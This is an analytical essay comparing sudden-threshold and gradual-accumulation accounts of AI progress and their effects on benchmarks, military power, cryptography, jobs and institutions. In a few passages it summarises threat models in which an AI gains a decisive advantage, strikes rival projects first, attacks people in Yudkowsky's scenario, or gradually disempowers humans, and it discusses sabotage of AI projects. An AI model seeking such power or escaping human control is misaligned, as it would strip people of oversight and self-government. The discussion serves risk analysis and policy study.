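ARC-AGI-3 is a recent case. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes it as a test of how efficiently an AI agent learns unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the leading models scored under 1 per cent. Claude Opus 5 took a clear lead when Anthropic released it in July. In November, Mowshowitz reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had become the first model to score 100 per cent, in a run that ARC Prize verified.

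That run used a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79. So almost 30 of Astra's 100 points came from the adapted setup. This fits the view that ability depends partly on how a system is assembled, though most of Astra's score still came from the model itself.

A test of this kind is useful to its designers only if people find it easy and current models fail it, so scores start near zero, at the flat bottom of the curve. AI Impacts' list has a similar selection effect, because it included trends that somebody expected to be interesting. If ability had risen by equal monthly steps on the exam formula's scale, taking the score from 1 per cent in March to 79 in November, the monthly scores would have been 1, 2, 4, 9, 16, 29, 46, 64 and 79. These scores form a steep curve, but someone who looked only in March and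 November would see a leap.

These monthly figures are an illustration, but they show that we can't tell the two accounts apart from the result without the scores in between. The result does rule out a slow accumulation, because models closed almost the whole gap with people in less than a year on a test designed around the models' weaknesses.

### Open problems in mathematics

The standard for solving an open problem in mathematics is even stricter, because an argument with one gap proves nothing. A steadily improving system would have had nothing to show on Navier–Stokes until it could complete the proof, so its success would look sudden.

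OpenAI began that effort because its newest model had shown a leap in ability, which favors the threshold account. But the company also put about 10,000 agents on the problem, and a model can reach a result with a burst of effort that it would have missed with less.

The record looks more gradual on problems where a computer can score partial progress. In 2025, more than a year before the Navier–Stokes proof, AlphaEvolve improved on the best known answers to about a fifth of the open problems it tried. The accumulation account predicts such smaller gains before a large one, though a believer in a threshold could reply that improving a known answer takes a different skill from proving a theorem.

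## What each account predicts for war and military power

The atomic bomb, the standard example of a technological jump in AI Impacts' record, gave the United States a nuclear monopoly from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Yet the United States did not come to rule the world. Anyone who expects more from an AI lead needs a reason to think it would be larger, last longer or be easier to use than the American nuclear lead.

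### From a lead to a monopoly

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that the first project's chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning dominance over all rivals, depends on its lead over the nearest rival and the length of the takeoff. In past races, the leader was usually a few months to a few years ahead. The Soviet bomb came 49 months after the American one, and the first American satellite about four months after Sputnik. If a takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else has started. If it lasts decades, rivals have time to copy, steal or reinvent whatever the leader has.

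*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes a fast case. By September 2027 an invented American company is running 300,000 copies of an AI researcher, each of which thinks roughly 50 times as fast as a person, so a week is equivalent to about a year of research. Its Chinese rival is about two months behind, which amounts to more than eight years of research, twice the American lead in nuclear weapons. The lead would be much shorter at a lower speed. Davidson and Houlden expected software to improve only about eight times as fast after AI took over the research, and at that rate two months would amount to 16 months of research.

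*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue others while their nuclear deterrents still worked, for example with a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would also cancel those deterrents, and might come from sensors that reveal every submarine or a missile defence that stops any retaliation. Only a strategic monopoly would be decisive in Bostrom's sense.

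*Superintelligence Strategy* compares a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The comparison overstates the role of technology, because Cortés also had tens of thousands of indigenous allies and a smallpox epidemic weakened the Aztecs.

Bostrom also considered whether the holder of such an advantage would use it to form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making authority at the top. The United States may have been in a position to try this in the late 1940s, and Bostrom thought human caution helped explain why it did not. Leaders dislike staking everything on a gamble, even a good one, and they are rarely sure of their own strength. An AI might not share those inhibitions. But the American lead was also smaller than it looked, since the country had only about nine atomic bombs in 1946.

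In *The Singleton Paradox*, written for a military readership, Zweibelson (2023) argues that a singleton could either end war for good or set off a catastrophic war between those who have one and those who are about to. People kept control of the new weapon in earlier arms races, but the winner of this one would hand control to the machine. The machine might then see rival projects as threats and strike first. Nuclear deterrence has worked partly because both sides share a human fear of annihilation, which a machine might not feel.

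This argument assumes that the first superintelligence would gain total control, and Zweibelson does not explain how. He does usefully distinguish a superintelligence from a singleton, since several superintelligent systems with separate wills would be several powers. The singleton is therefore a prediction that only one power will exist, and it depends on the threshold account being right about the size of the lead.

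### The nuclear obstacle

To gain a strategic monopoly, a country would need a way to overcome other countries' nuclear weapons. In a paper collected in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to provide such a way.

The attacker would have to destroy nearly all of the enemy's weapons in a first strike or stop nearly all of them from arriving. A first strike means finding and hitting submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at the same moment, using thousands of pieces of equipment that nobody can test together under real conditions. Small chances of failure add up across many targets, as they do across the steps of a long task. An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 200 targets has a 13 per cent chance of destroying them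 all. Even at 99.9 per cent per target, the chance that at least one survives is 18 per cent, and one surviving weapon could destroy a city.

Failures need not be independent, because a single cyberattack on an enemy's command system could in principle disable everything at once. Fearon thinks this would be temporary, and that states can make such an attack very hard by isolating command systems from other networks and backing up encryption with printed tables of random codes. Defenders can also complicate an attack cheaply by multiplying decoys or moving missile submarines into lakes such as Superior and Baikal, out of reach of hostile navies.

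If Fearon is right, even a huge economic and military lead would not be enough to conquer a nuclear state. He compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, which the side willing to take the greater risk wins. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and about 7 per cent of America's, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion far too dangerous.

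Fearon's argument has two limits. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so subnuclear dominance could be close to decisive against the others. The argument also depends on a threatened state having time to adapt. If AI weakened its deterrent within weeks, the state might not be able to harden its command system or build decoys fast enough. Fearon accepts that a rush to restore deterrence would be dangerous. He also concedes that an AI able to control leaders' minds would defeat his argument, though he regards that as fanciful.

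### Racing, secrecy and sabotage

If a small lead can become a decisive one, first place is worth far more than second, and states would accept risks that they would normally refuse. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that states in an AI race might accept a risk of 10 per cent or more of losing control of their own system, which is over 30,000 times Compton's limit.

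States would also hide their own progress and try to stop their rivals'. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal the American company's best model. The American government retaliates with cyberattacks, but they do little damage because China has moved much of its computing into one well-defended zone. American officials later draw up plans to bomb Chinese data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues recall a real parallel from the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

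They propose to turn this danger into a form of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It works like this:

1. A state makes a bid for superintelligence and a strategic monopoly.
2. Its rivals see a threat to their survival whether the bid succeeds or the state loses control of its AI.
3. They sabotage the project, first by covertly degrading the training of the system and, if that fails, by attacking data centres.
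4. Because every state expects this, none makes the bid.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already close to this situation. To keep it stable, they want states to make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of those centres to avoid mistakes.

Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* sets out objections that he and two colleagues had raised at RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government. Neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. They also couldn't know enough about each other's progress to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to strike. A state that moved fast enough might become too strong to attack before its rival acted. Both sides would watch each other for signs of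 a breakthrough and might attack over a false alarm.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is hard to judge, because a training run looks much the same from outside whether or not it produces a breakthrough. A state that relies on sabotage has to act before the danger is clear. Nuclear deterrence never required such judgments, because each side only had to know that it could retaliate after an attack.

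Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage, so threats of sabotage are likely whether or not anyone endorses them. That may well be true, but the threats may not work. The Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's nuclear facilities without ending the programme, and AI is easier to copy than a centrifuge. Burning down a data centre would not destroy a model whose owner has stored copies elsewhere, though it would slow development of the next one.

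Covert attacks are also hard to deter by threatening retaliation, because the victim may not know whom to punish. Karl Mueller of RAND, in another paper that Kreps and colleagues published, notes that nobody could bomb American data centres anonymously, but a state might sabotage software or corrupt an employee without leaving proof. He therefore also considers protecting AI sites well enough that attacks look pointless, and offering rivals reasons to accept being behind.

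### Belief in a threshold as a cause of racing

States base these choices on their expectations, which can be wrong. In a mathematical model of the race from RAND, states weigh the benefit they expect from being first against the risks they see.

In a toy example, whether a state gains by racing depends on how much it values being first. Two equal rivals each have a 50 per cent chance of being first. If only one races, its chance rises to 80 per cent and the other's falls to 20. Each state that races also adds 5 percentage points to the risk of a disaster that would hurt both. So whatever its rival does, a state that races raises its chance of being first by 30 points and the risk of disaster by 5. Racing is worthwhile if being first is worth more than a sixth of the damage from the disaster. A leader who thinks first place brings lasting supremacy will value it far above that, while one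 who expects rivals to catch up within a year may not. If both race, each still has a 50 per cent chance, but the risk of disaster is 10 points higher than if neither had.

The states would make the same decision even if there were no threshold, because they act only on their estimate of the prize. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) makes a historical version of this argument. Vinge had included the desire for competitive advantage among the forces that would bring about the singularity. Fisher and Severini write that if AGI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. Their evidence is a reading of what prominent writers on AI have said, and they don't measure how much any government or company sped up because of it.

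Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also think the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage drives an all-out race. They advise the United States to prepare to ride out whatever happens by making its AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Mazarr proposes a similar alternative to sabotage, in which the two powers promise not to attack each other's AI projects, keep investing so that neither falls far behind, and above all make their societies more resilient. Both strategies make sense if abilities accumulate, and they would still be useful if a threshold came.

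Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, who also wrote papers for the 2025 collection, disagree about whether a faster race would be more dangerous. Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when states are guessing about each other, so a quick and open race could shorten it. Brundage expects speed to make companies and governments cut corners on safety and security. A race that people believe will end in supremacy is unlikely to be open, which counts against Kreps's claim that racing could shorten the dangerous period.

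Most of this danger still lies in the future. According to Mazarr, American officials think the United States is ahead and can stay there, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which using AI matters as much as inventing it. Neither side appears to expect a sudden strategic defeat, but a single dramatic breakthrough could change that even if it did not bring anyone close to supremacy.

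### Advantage one field at a time

If superhuman ability arrives piece by piece, a state may lead its rivals in codebreaking, trail them in drones and match them in weapons design. It must also turn each ability into something its forces can use. Historians and political scientists have a good deal of evidence about how states do this.

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that the spread of a military innovation depends on what it costs and how much an armed force has to reorganise to use it. Rich established powers benefit when the main obstacle is money, but newcomers can overtake them when it is reorganisation, because newcomers have fewer habits and careers to protect. Britain completed the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but the United States and Japan built their Pacific fleets around carriers. Armies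 can be slow to adapt even when a threat is close. Zweibelson recounts that a month before Germany's tanks entered Poland in 1939, the US Army was still arguing for horse cavalry.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding reached a similar conclusion about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). General-purpose technologies such as electricity improve many industries over several decades. The countries that spread them widely gained the most, even when others led in the newest industries. In the late nineteenth century Germany dominated advanced chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead, partly because it trained many ordinary mechanical engineers who used new machine tools throughout the economy. On this view, counting excellent AI laboratories is a poor way to predict which country will be strongest.

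Secrets also leak. *Relying on the Kindness of Machines* (Eshelman and Derrick, 2015), an early article on the singularity in an American military journal, uses the example of gunpowder. Chinese alchemists discovered it in the ninth century, but China failed to keep the recipe to itself. In the fifteenth century the Ottomans, who had neither invented gunpowder nor been the first to use it, broke through the walls of Constantinople with cannon.

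Six centuries is no guide to how fast AI will spread, since anyone can copy software in seconds. But copying a model is only part of adopting it. In Fearon's example, an AI has a brilliant design for a drone swarm, but someone still has to build the factories, settle thousands of small production decisions, and train units to fight with the new weapon. He suspects that the biggest military gain from AGI will go to the country that uses it to make its arms industry far more efficient, and that this depends more on the country's institutions than on its AI.

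A country that expects this may not want to win the race. Mueller suggests that China might prefer to be a "fast follower", letting American companies do the expensive work and relying on its ability to apply the results. China would then have little reason to launch preventive attacks and strong reason to spy.

The strongest reply from the threshold side is that AI might also do the work of adoption. It could design the factory, write the software that connects old systems and train the staff. Every lag in Horowitz's and Ding's cases came from people who had to learn something, and a capable enough AI would shorten those lags. It could not remove them all, because machine tools take time to make, concrete takes time to set, and a general who distrusts a new weapon can delay it for years. The military forecasts depend heavily on how much of the adoption lag comes from thinking and how much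 from building and persuading.

Leads in different fields would also have different effects. On land, Fearon expects better surveillance and targeting to help the defender, because attackers have to cross open ground. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to help the attacker in biology and against power and water systems, where operators sometimes leave known software flaws unrepaired for years. If advantages stay separate, countries could therefore be harder to invade but more vulnerable to biological attacks and attacks on infrastructure. Fearon worries most that individuals and small groups will gain the means to make biological or chemical weapons. This would happen as abilities spread, and no state would need to pull ahead.

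### The cryptography findings of 2026

In 2026, AI became superhuman at one strategically important skill, cryptanalysis. Governments, banks and armies rely on cryptography, and whoever can break it can read their messages or impersonate them.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) describes two attacks that researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on AES, the most widely used cipher, shortened to fewer rounds of scrambling. Neither affected a system in use.

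On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch can't fix them, and users have to switch to different methods. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*.

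The government responded much as the threshold account would predict. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the United States, had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. HeadTopics describes a narrower request, to limit such work to tightly defined teams in close contact with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause in their statement. They pointed out that labs outside the United States are also doing research, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing down would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

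The lead itself looks more like what the accumulation account predicts. Two rival companies made such discoveries separately within a few months, so neither had a monopoly even inside one country. The discovery's value to an attacker also depends on how quickly other people adopt replacement methods. The weaknesses do not affect the methods that NIST, the American standards agency, has approved to resist quantum computers, and both companies plan to move their own systems to those methods in the first half of 2027. Once everyone has moved, the discovery will be of little use against new messages, though a spy agency could still use it to decode encrypted traffic it had already recorded.

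In July, the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that there could hardly be a better moment for AI to get good at breaking codes, since the world was already changing its cryptographic standards (quoted in Willison, 2026). NIST had published the first of the new standards only in August 2024, so if AI had reached the same ability ten years earlier, there would have been no approved replacement to move to.

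Secrecy may not hold for long either. According to Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026), the Financial Times reported that security at OpenAI and Anthropic was at about the third of RAND's five levels or slightly below. That is enough to stop ordinary attackers but not espionage by a foreign state. An ability that two laboratories found independently and a third party might steal is a weak basis for supremacy.

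A defender of the threshold account can reasonably reply that these discoveries came from the kind of general model that was also solving famous problems in mathematics, not from a specialised codebreaking machine. A project with a long lead in general ability might therefore make similar discoveries in many fields at once, and rivals might not have replacements ready in all of them. The cryptography case counts against a large lead mainly because the two companies were so close together. If one had been two years ahead, the other would have had nothing to report, and the public might not have known that anything was wrong.

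### The battlefield singularity

Chinese military writers use the word "singularity" for something narrower than the arrival of superintelligence. In a 2016 article on a Chinese military news site, Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College predicted that the pace of combat would rise until "the human brain can no longer cope". Commanders would then have to leave most decisions to machines, and people would mostly watch and occasionally step in. Elsa Kania's 2017 report for the Center for a New American Security, *Battlefield Singularity*, introduced the idea to many English-speaking readers. Bariiev's *The Singularity Warfare* (2025) presents Chen's passage as a statement by China's defence ministry, but it was one officer-scholar's forecast and is poor evidence of how close China is to a force in which machines make most decisions.

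War can reach the point where humans decide too slowly without any general intelligence. Suppose a base has ten operators, each of whom needs 30 seconds to identify an incoming drone and decide whether to shoot. Together they can handle 20 a minute. If 19 arrive every minute, they keep up. If 25 arrive, the backlog grows by five a minute, and after ten minutes there are 50 drones that nobody has looked at. The attacker has increased the pace only a little, but the defender must now automate the decision or lose the base. Separate narrow modules that recognise drones, track them and assign guns to them would be enough. Steady improvements in separate abilities can therefore produce a real and sudden threshold.

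Combat also becomes too fast for human decisions at different times for different tasks. Since 1980, American warships have carried the Phalanx gun, which can find and shoot at incoming missiles by itself because a crew may have only seconds to react. Zweibelson mentions systems that trace a mortar round back to its launcher within seconds so that artillery can fire back at once. Both tasks reached that point long before anyone talked about a battlefield singularity.

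The war in Ukraine is the best test so far of whether the same is happening across a whole battlefield. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of attack drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal described a Ukrainian unit that had used swarming software from the company Swarmer more than a hundred times, usually with three drones. The drones coordinated the timing of their strikes, but a person still decided whether to attack. The operation needed three people instead of nine.

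Armies adopted this autonomy mainly because jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so the drone has to manage the last stretch alone. Chen did not emphasise this reason. Both sides also used drones that trail a long fibre-optic cable, which keeps a human pilot in control because nobody can jam it. The cable would have been pointless if people had become too slow to fly drones, so in 2025 lost radio links were pushing armies toward autonomy more than the slowness of human pilots was.

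Adaptation was fast, though. Bariiev quotes Vladimir Putin as saying that the methods of fighting change every month, and that an army that falls a few weeks behind suffers higher losses. This is a strong case of field-by-field advantage, in which each side copies the other's improvements and no lead lasts. It is also a reason to be cautious about forecasts. In 2018 Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who studies autonomous weapons, thought small drone swarms were a near-term prospect and AI-run swarming across an entire battlefield was probably decades away, if it came at all. Small swarms were in combat within seven years. Three drones are still very far from a battlefield full of them, but getting there may take more drones and better coordination software rather than a new kind of intelligence.

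A battlefield singularity would not give anyone a decisive strategic advantage by itself. If both sides automate, the war speeds up without giving either a monopoly. The danger is that a crisis could escalate before leaders understand it. Fearon mentions one effect that might reduce this danger. If AI makes it easy to break into military systems, commanders will be less sure that their own equipment will work and may hesitate to start a complicated operation.

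### What states could agree on

Arms control worked for nuclear weapons partly because states could count missiles and monitor reactors. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for such agreements. Civilian and military systems often run the same software on the same chips, so an inspector who could verify a limit would also learn a country's military and commercial secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that sets common standards, such as distinct hardware or watermarks, to make military AI recognisable.

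If there is a single threshold, states would need to control only a few very large projects, which need so many chips that Hendrycks and colleagues compare chips with uranium. But a state would gain more by cheating than under any earlier treaty. If abilities accumulate gradually, states have less to gain by cheating on any one agreement, and the United States and China might share an interest in keeping biological weapons away from terrorists. But they would need a separate agreement for every dangerous ability, and the NSA's request to two companies suggests that the first attempts may be improvised.

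| | Threshold account | Accumulation account |
|---|---|---|
| Warning time | Perhaps only weeks or months, with signs that rivals can easily misread | Years for the change as a whole, but perhaps months for a single ability |
| Size of lead | Small at first, then decisive | Large in some fields and small in others, and short-lived unless the leader also adopts faster |
| Number of powers | One in the end, unless sabotage or a loss of control prevents it | Several states, along with companies and small groups that hold dangerous abilities |
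| Arms control | A few agreements on the largest projects, with very strong reasons to cheat | Many narrow agreements, with weaker reasons to cheat but more to inspect |

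## What each account predicts for work, institutions and public life

In the essay where he derived his infinity point, subtitled *Reflections on social effects*, Solomonoff used the term "future shock" for the effect of a century's inventions arriving in one year. Technology had previously spread slowly enough for people to adjust, he argued, and they had still handled much of it badly. His example was nuclear energy. After decades of thought, the weapons had in his view brought no security, and American nuclear power had cost far more than expected.

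Solomonoff suggested using the machines to cope with their own inventions. They could explain each new technology in terms people understand, and people would be foolish to use one that nobody could explain to them. The machines could also predict the results of a policy before anyone tried it.

Solomonoff saw that public predictions change what people do. If a machine announces a traffic jam on one road, drivers avoid the road and the jam never forms. If it announces that a bank will fail, depositors take out their money and the bank fails, though it might have survived if the machine had called it sound. Either announcement about the bank would come true, so whoever picks one is choosing the outcome. He wanted the machine to have ethical guidelines for such choices, or a human go-between to make them. He also warned that people could feed it selected data until it gave the answer they wanted.

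The advice assumes that people will be free to refuse what they don't understand. But hundreds of millions of people already use language models whose inner workings nobody can fully explain, and states or companies competing with each other have even less reason to wait for an explanation.

### Tasks and weak links

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A firm gives a task to a machine when the machine can do it more cheaply than a person at current wages. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarizes Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's result that automation displaces people from the task but also raises productivity, which increases demand for the remaining work. The effect on jobs depends on which force is stronger.

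If a firm has ten bookkeepers who spend half their time entering figures and half advising clients, and software takes over the data entry, five of them can serve the same clients. If lower prices then more than double the number of clients, the firm will need more than ten bookkeepers. If the number of clients less than doubles, it will need fewer.

Charles Jones, whose 1995 model of innovation underlies the estimates of r, has applied this approach to the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume that every task is essential, so the economy has weak links. They ask what would happen if machines could do some tasks in unlimited quantity at no cost:

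gain factor for output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of GDP that now pays for those tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti set σ to 0.3 in their main model.

| Tasks that machines do without limit | Share of GDP | Gain if σ = 0.3 | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All software | 2% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All work done at a computer | 33% | 19% | 50% | 238% |

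Unlimited free software would add only about 1 or 2 per cent to output unless tasks can easily substitute for one another. This estimate assumes that workers freed by the software stay idle, so the gain would be larger if they moved to other tasks.

Past growth fits this picture. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87 per cent of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. Better machines for the same old tasks would have run into the weak links. (To find out which tasks had been automated and when, they asked ChatGPT, which they call a "heroic measurement".)

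The forecasts depend on how fast machines improve. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, annual growth rises from 2 per cent to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Even this explosion takes decades, because it happens only when machines take over the last tasks that limit output.

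Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about one of Jones's talks, accepts much of this but expects automation to come sooner. It puts Jones's fastest scenario at 13 per cent growth by 2040 and itself predicts at least 30 per cent.

### When machines reach the last tasks

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) starts from similar assumptions but concentrates on wages. It ranks tasks by the computing power a machine needs to do them, so machines can do more of them as computing power grows. As long as many essential tasks require people, labour is scarce and wages are high. Eventually machines can do so many tasks that there isn't enough capital to cover them all. People then have to work alongside machines on the same tasks, and the wage falls to what an equivalent amount of capital earns.

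With Korinek and Suh's starting values, this happens when machines can do 82 per cent of tasks. Their equations give the following results if the stock of capital doesn't grow:

| Tasks machines can do | Output (start = 100) | Wage (start = 100) | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 100 | 100 | 66% |
| 70% | 119 | 83 | 46% |
| 80% | 131 | 44 | 22% |
| 82% | 131 | 36 | 18% |

Wages fall by almost two-thirds while people are still essential for 18 per cent of tasks. In practice, investment adds capital, which makes labour scarcer again and pushes wages up, so the outcome depends on whether automation or investment moves faster. In the simulation where machines learn every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up, after which the economy grows at 18 per cent a year. If machines learn every task in five years, wages collapse after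 about three. In another simulation, AI automates many tasks quickly but leaves a long tail of difficult ones. Wages collapse and then start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

Workers could face a sudden break even if machine abilities improve gradually and one at a time, because the break comes from the balance between labour and capital.

The two papers differ less than their conclusions suggest. In Jones and Tonetti's model, capital's share of income rises to 100 per cent if machines eventually do everything. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) similarly finds that labour's share of GDP goes to zero, and that wages settle at the cost of the computing that could replace a worker. Labour's share can vanish without pay falling. If the economy grew a hundredfold and wages stayed the same, labour's share would drop from 60 per cent to 0.6 per cent, but workers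 could buy as much as before.

### Jobs and productivity in 2026

So far AI has affected the American economy mainly by raising demand, through data-centre construction and rising share prices. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate how GDP would differ without the data-centre boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend. About 1 percentage point of that went on imports, which add nothing to American output. The boom had therefore raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, or 0.6 per cent including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices.

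These estimates measure demand, so they would be the same even if the data centres turned out to be useless. Furman thinks AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also found small effects and concluded that the recent pickup in productivity probably began before generative AI spread. This looks more like Jones and Tonetti's slow forecast than their fast one, which starts with growth of 4.2 per cent a year.

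AI's effects on jobs are easier to see among young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, used payroll records to compare occupations more and less exposed to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the others, leaving a gap of 19 per cent. Experienced workers had no such gap, and base pay hardly changed. The losses were concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them, and in jobs that depend on textbook knowledge.

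Firms seem to be hiring fewer people rather than firing more. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found that unemployment had risen more in occupations exposed to AI because people took longer to find new jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes an estimate that the United States has 1.5 million, or about 4 per cent, fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implied. The pattern is similar in South Korea, where the Bank of Korea found that 94 per cent of the jobs young people had lost since 2022 were in highly exposed industries, while workers in their fifties gained jobs in those industries (*AI Job Shock Hits Young Workers First*, IBTimes UK).

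AI may not be the main cause. High interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom also reduced recruitment, and remote work may have too. Higher Ed Dive's *The economy is shutting young adults out of career-entry jobs, analysis finds* cites research suggesting that firms avoid hiring beginners they can't train in person. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap shrinks when they account for education. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 compared with either older graduates or young people without degrees. Both results could be right, since a graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take another job.

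The accumulation account would predict a change that affects one age group in some occupations. Such a change doesn't rule out a later break, because wages in Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario also rise slightly before they collapse. Stronger evidence of an approaching collapse would be falling pay for experienced workers in many occupations while output kept growing.

### How quickly institutions let AI in

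The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organizations change slowly. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came about forty years later, after they had redesigned factories around many small motors.

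Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be adopted especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. An AI tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospital. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly detected what doctors already knew. They also distinguish trying AI from relying on it. In August 2024, about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

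Carollo and colleagues' evidence from 2026 supports much of this. Adoption is growing fast among consumers and firms, but most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The case is weaker for work that firms can check easily and no regulator has to approve. OpenAI's rapid switch to coding AI in its own research is one example. IBTimes UK reports that Goldman Sachs found employment in American call centres 39 per cent below its historical trend, though the bank did not attribute the whole shortfall to AI.

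Regulators can authorize one ability at a time. Suppose a regulator lets an AI prescribe acne creams from a short list without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

If the physicians find no harmful prescription among 500 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. That may be acceptable for a low-risk treatment such as acne cream. To show that harm occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 cases, they would need about 30,000 patients without a single harmful prescription. Staged approval therefore takes longest for the most dangerous uses, however capable the AI is. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of arguments that AI could push economic growth above 30 per cent a year,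 also lists regulation among the things that could prevent such growth.

### Losing control suddenly or by degrees

On the threshold account, people lose control in an event. One system becomes stronger than everyone who might stop it, as in Yudkowsky's scenario, where the economy looks fairly normal until the AI attacks. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and five co-authors describe how people could lose control without any such attack:

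1. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers.
2. As AI does more of this work better and more cheaply, competition pushes each organization to rely on it.
3. Organizations that need people less have less reason to serve them.
4. People who have lost economic influence find it harder to defend their influence over politics and culture, and losses there weaken their economic position further.

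Every step can be a sensible decision by somebody, and no AI has to rebel. If workers' share of income fell from 66 to 18 per cent, as in the wage example above, strikes would be a much weaker threat. But the argument depends on machines being able to do nearly everything. In Jones and Tonetti's case where 3 per cent of tasks always need people, capital's share of income eventually falls to zero, and the people who do those tasks would have enormous bargaining power.

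The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) describes another gradual route, in which a society could survive each harm alone, but each leaves it less able to recover from the next. Her scenario combines manipulation by AI assistants, attacks on computer systems, biological threats, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. Each makes the others harder to deal with. For example, people who no longer trust official information are harder to protect during an epidemic.

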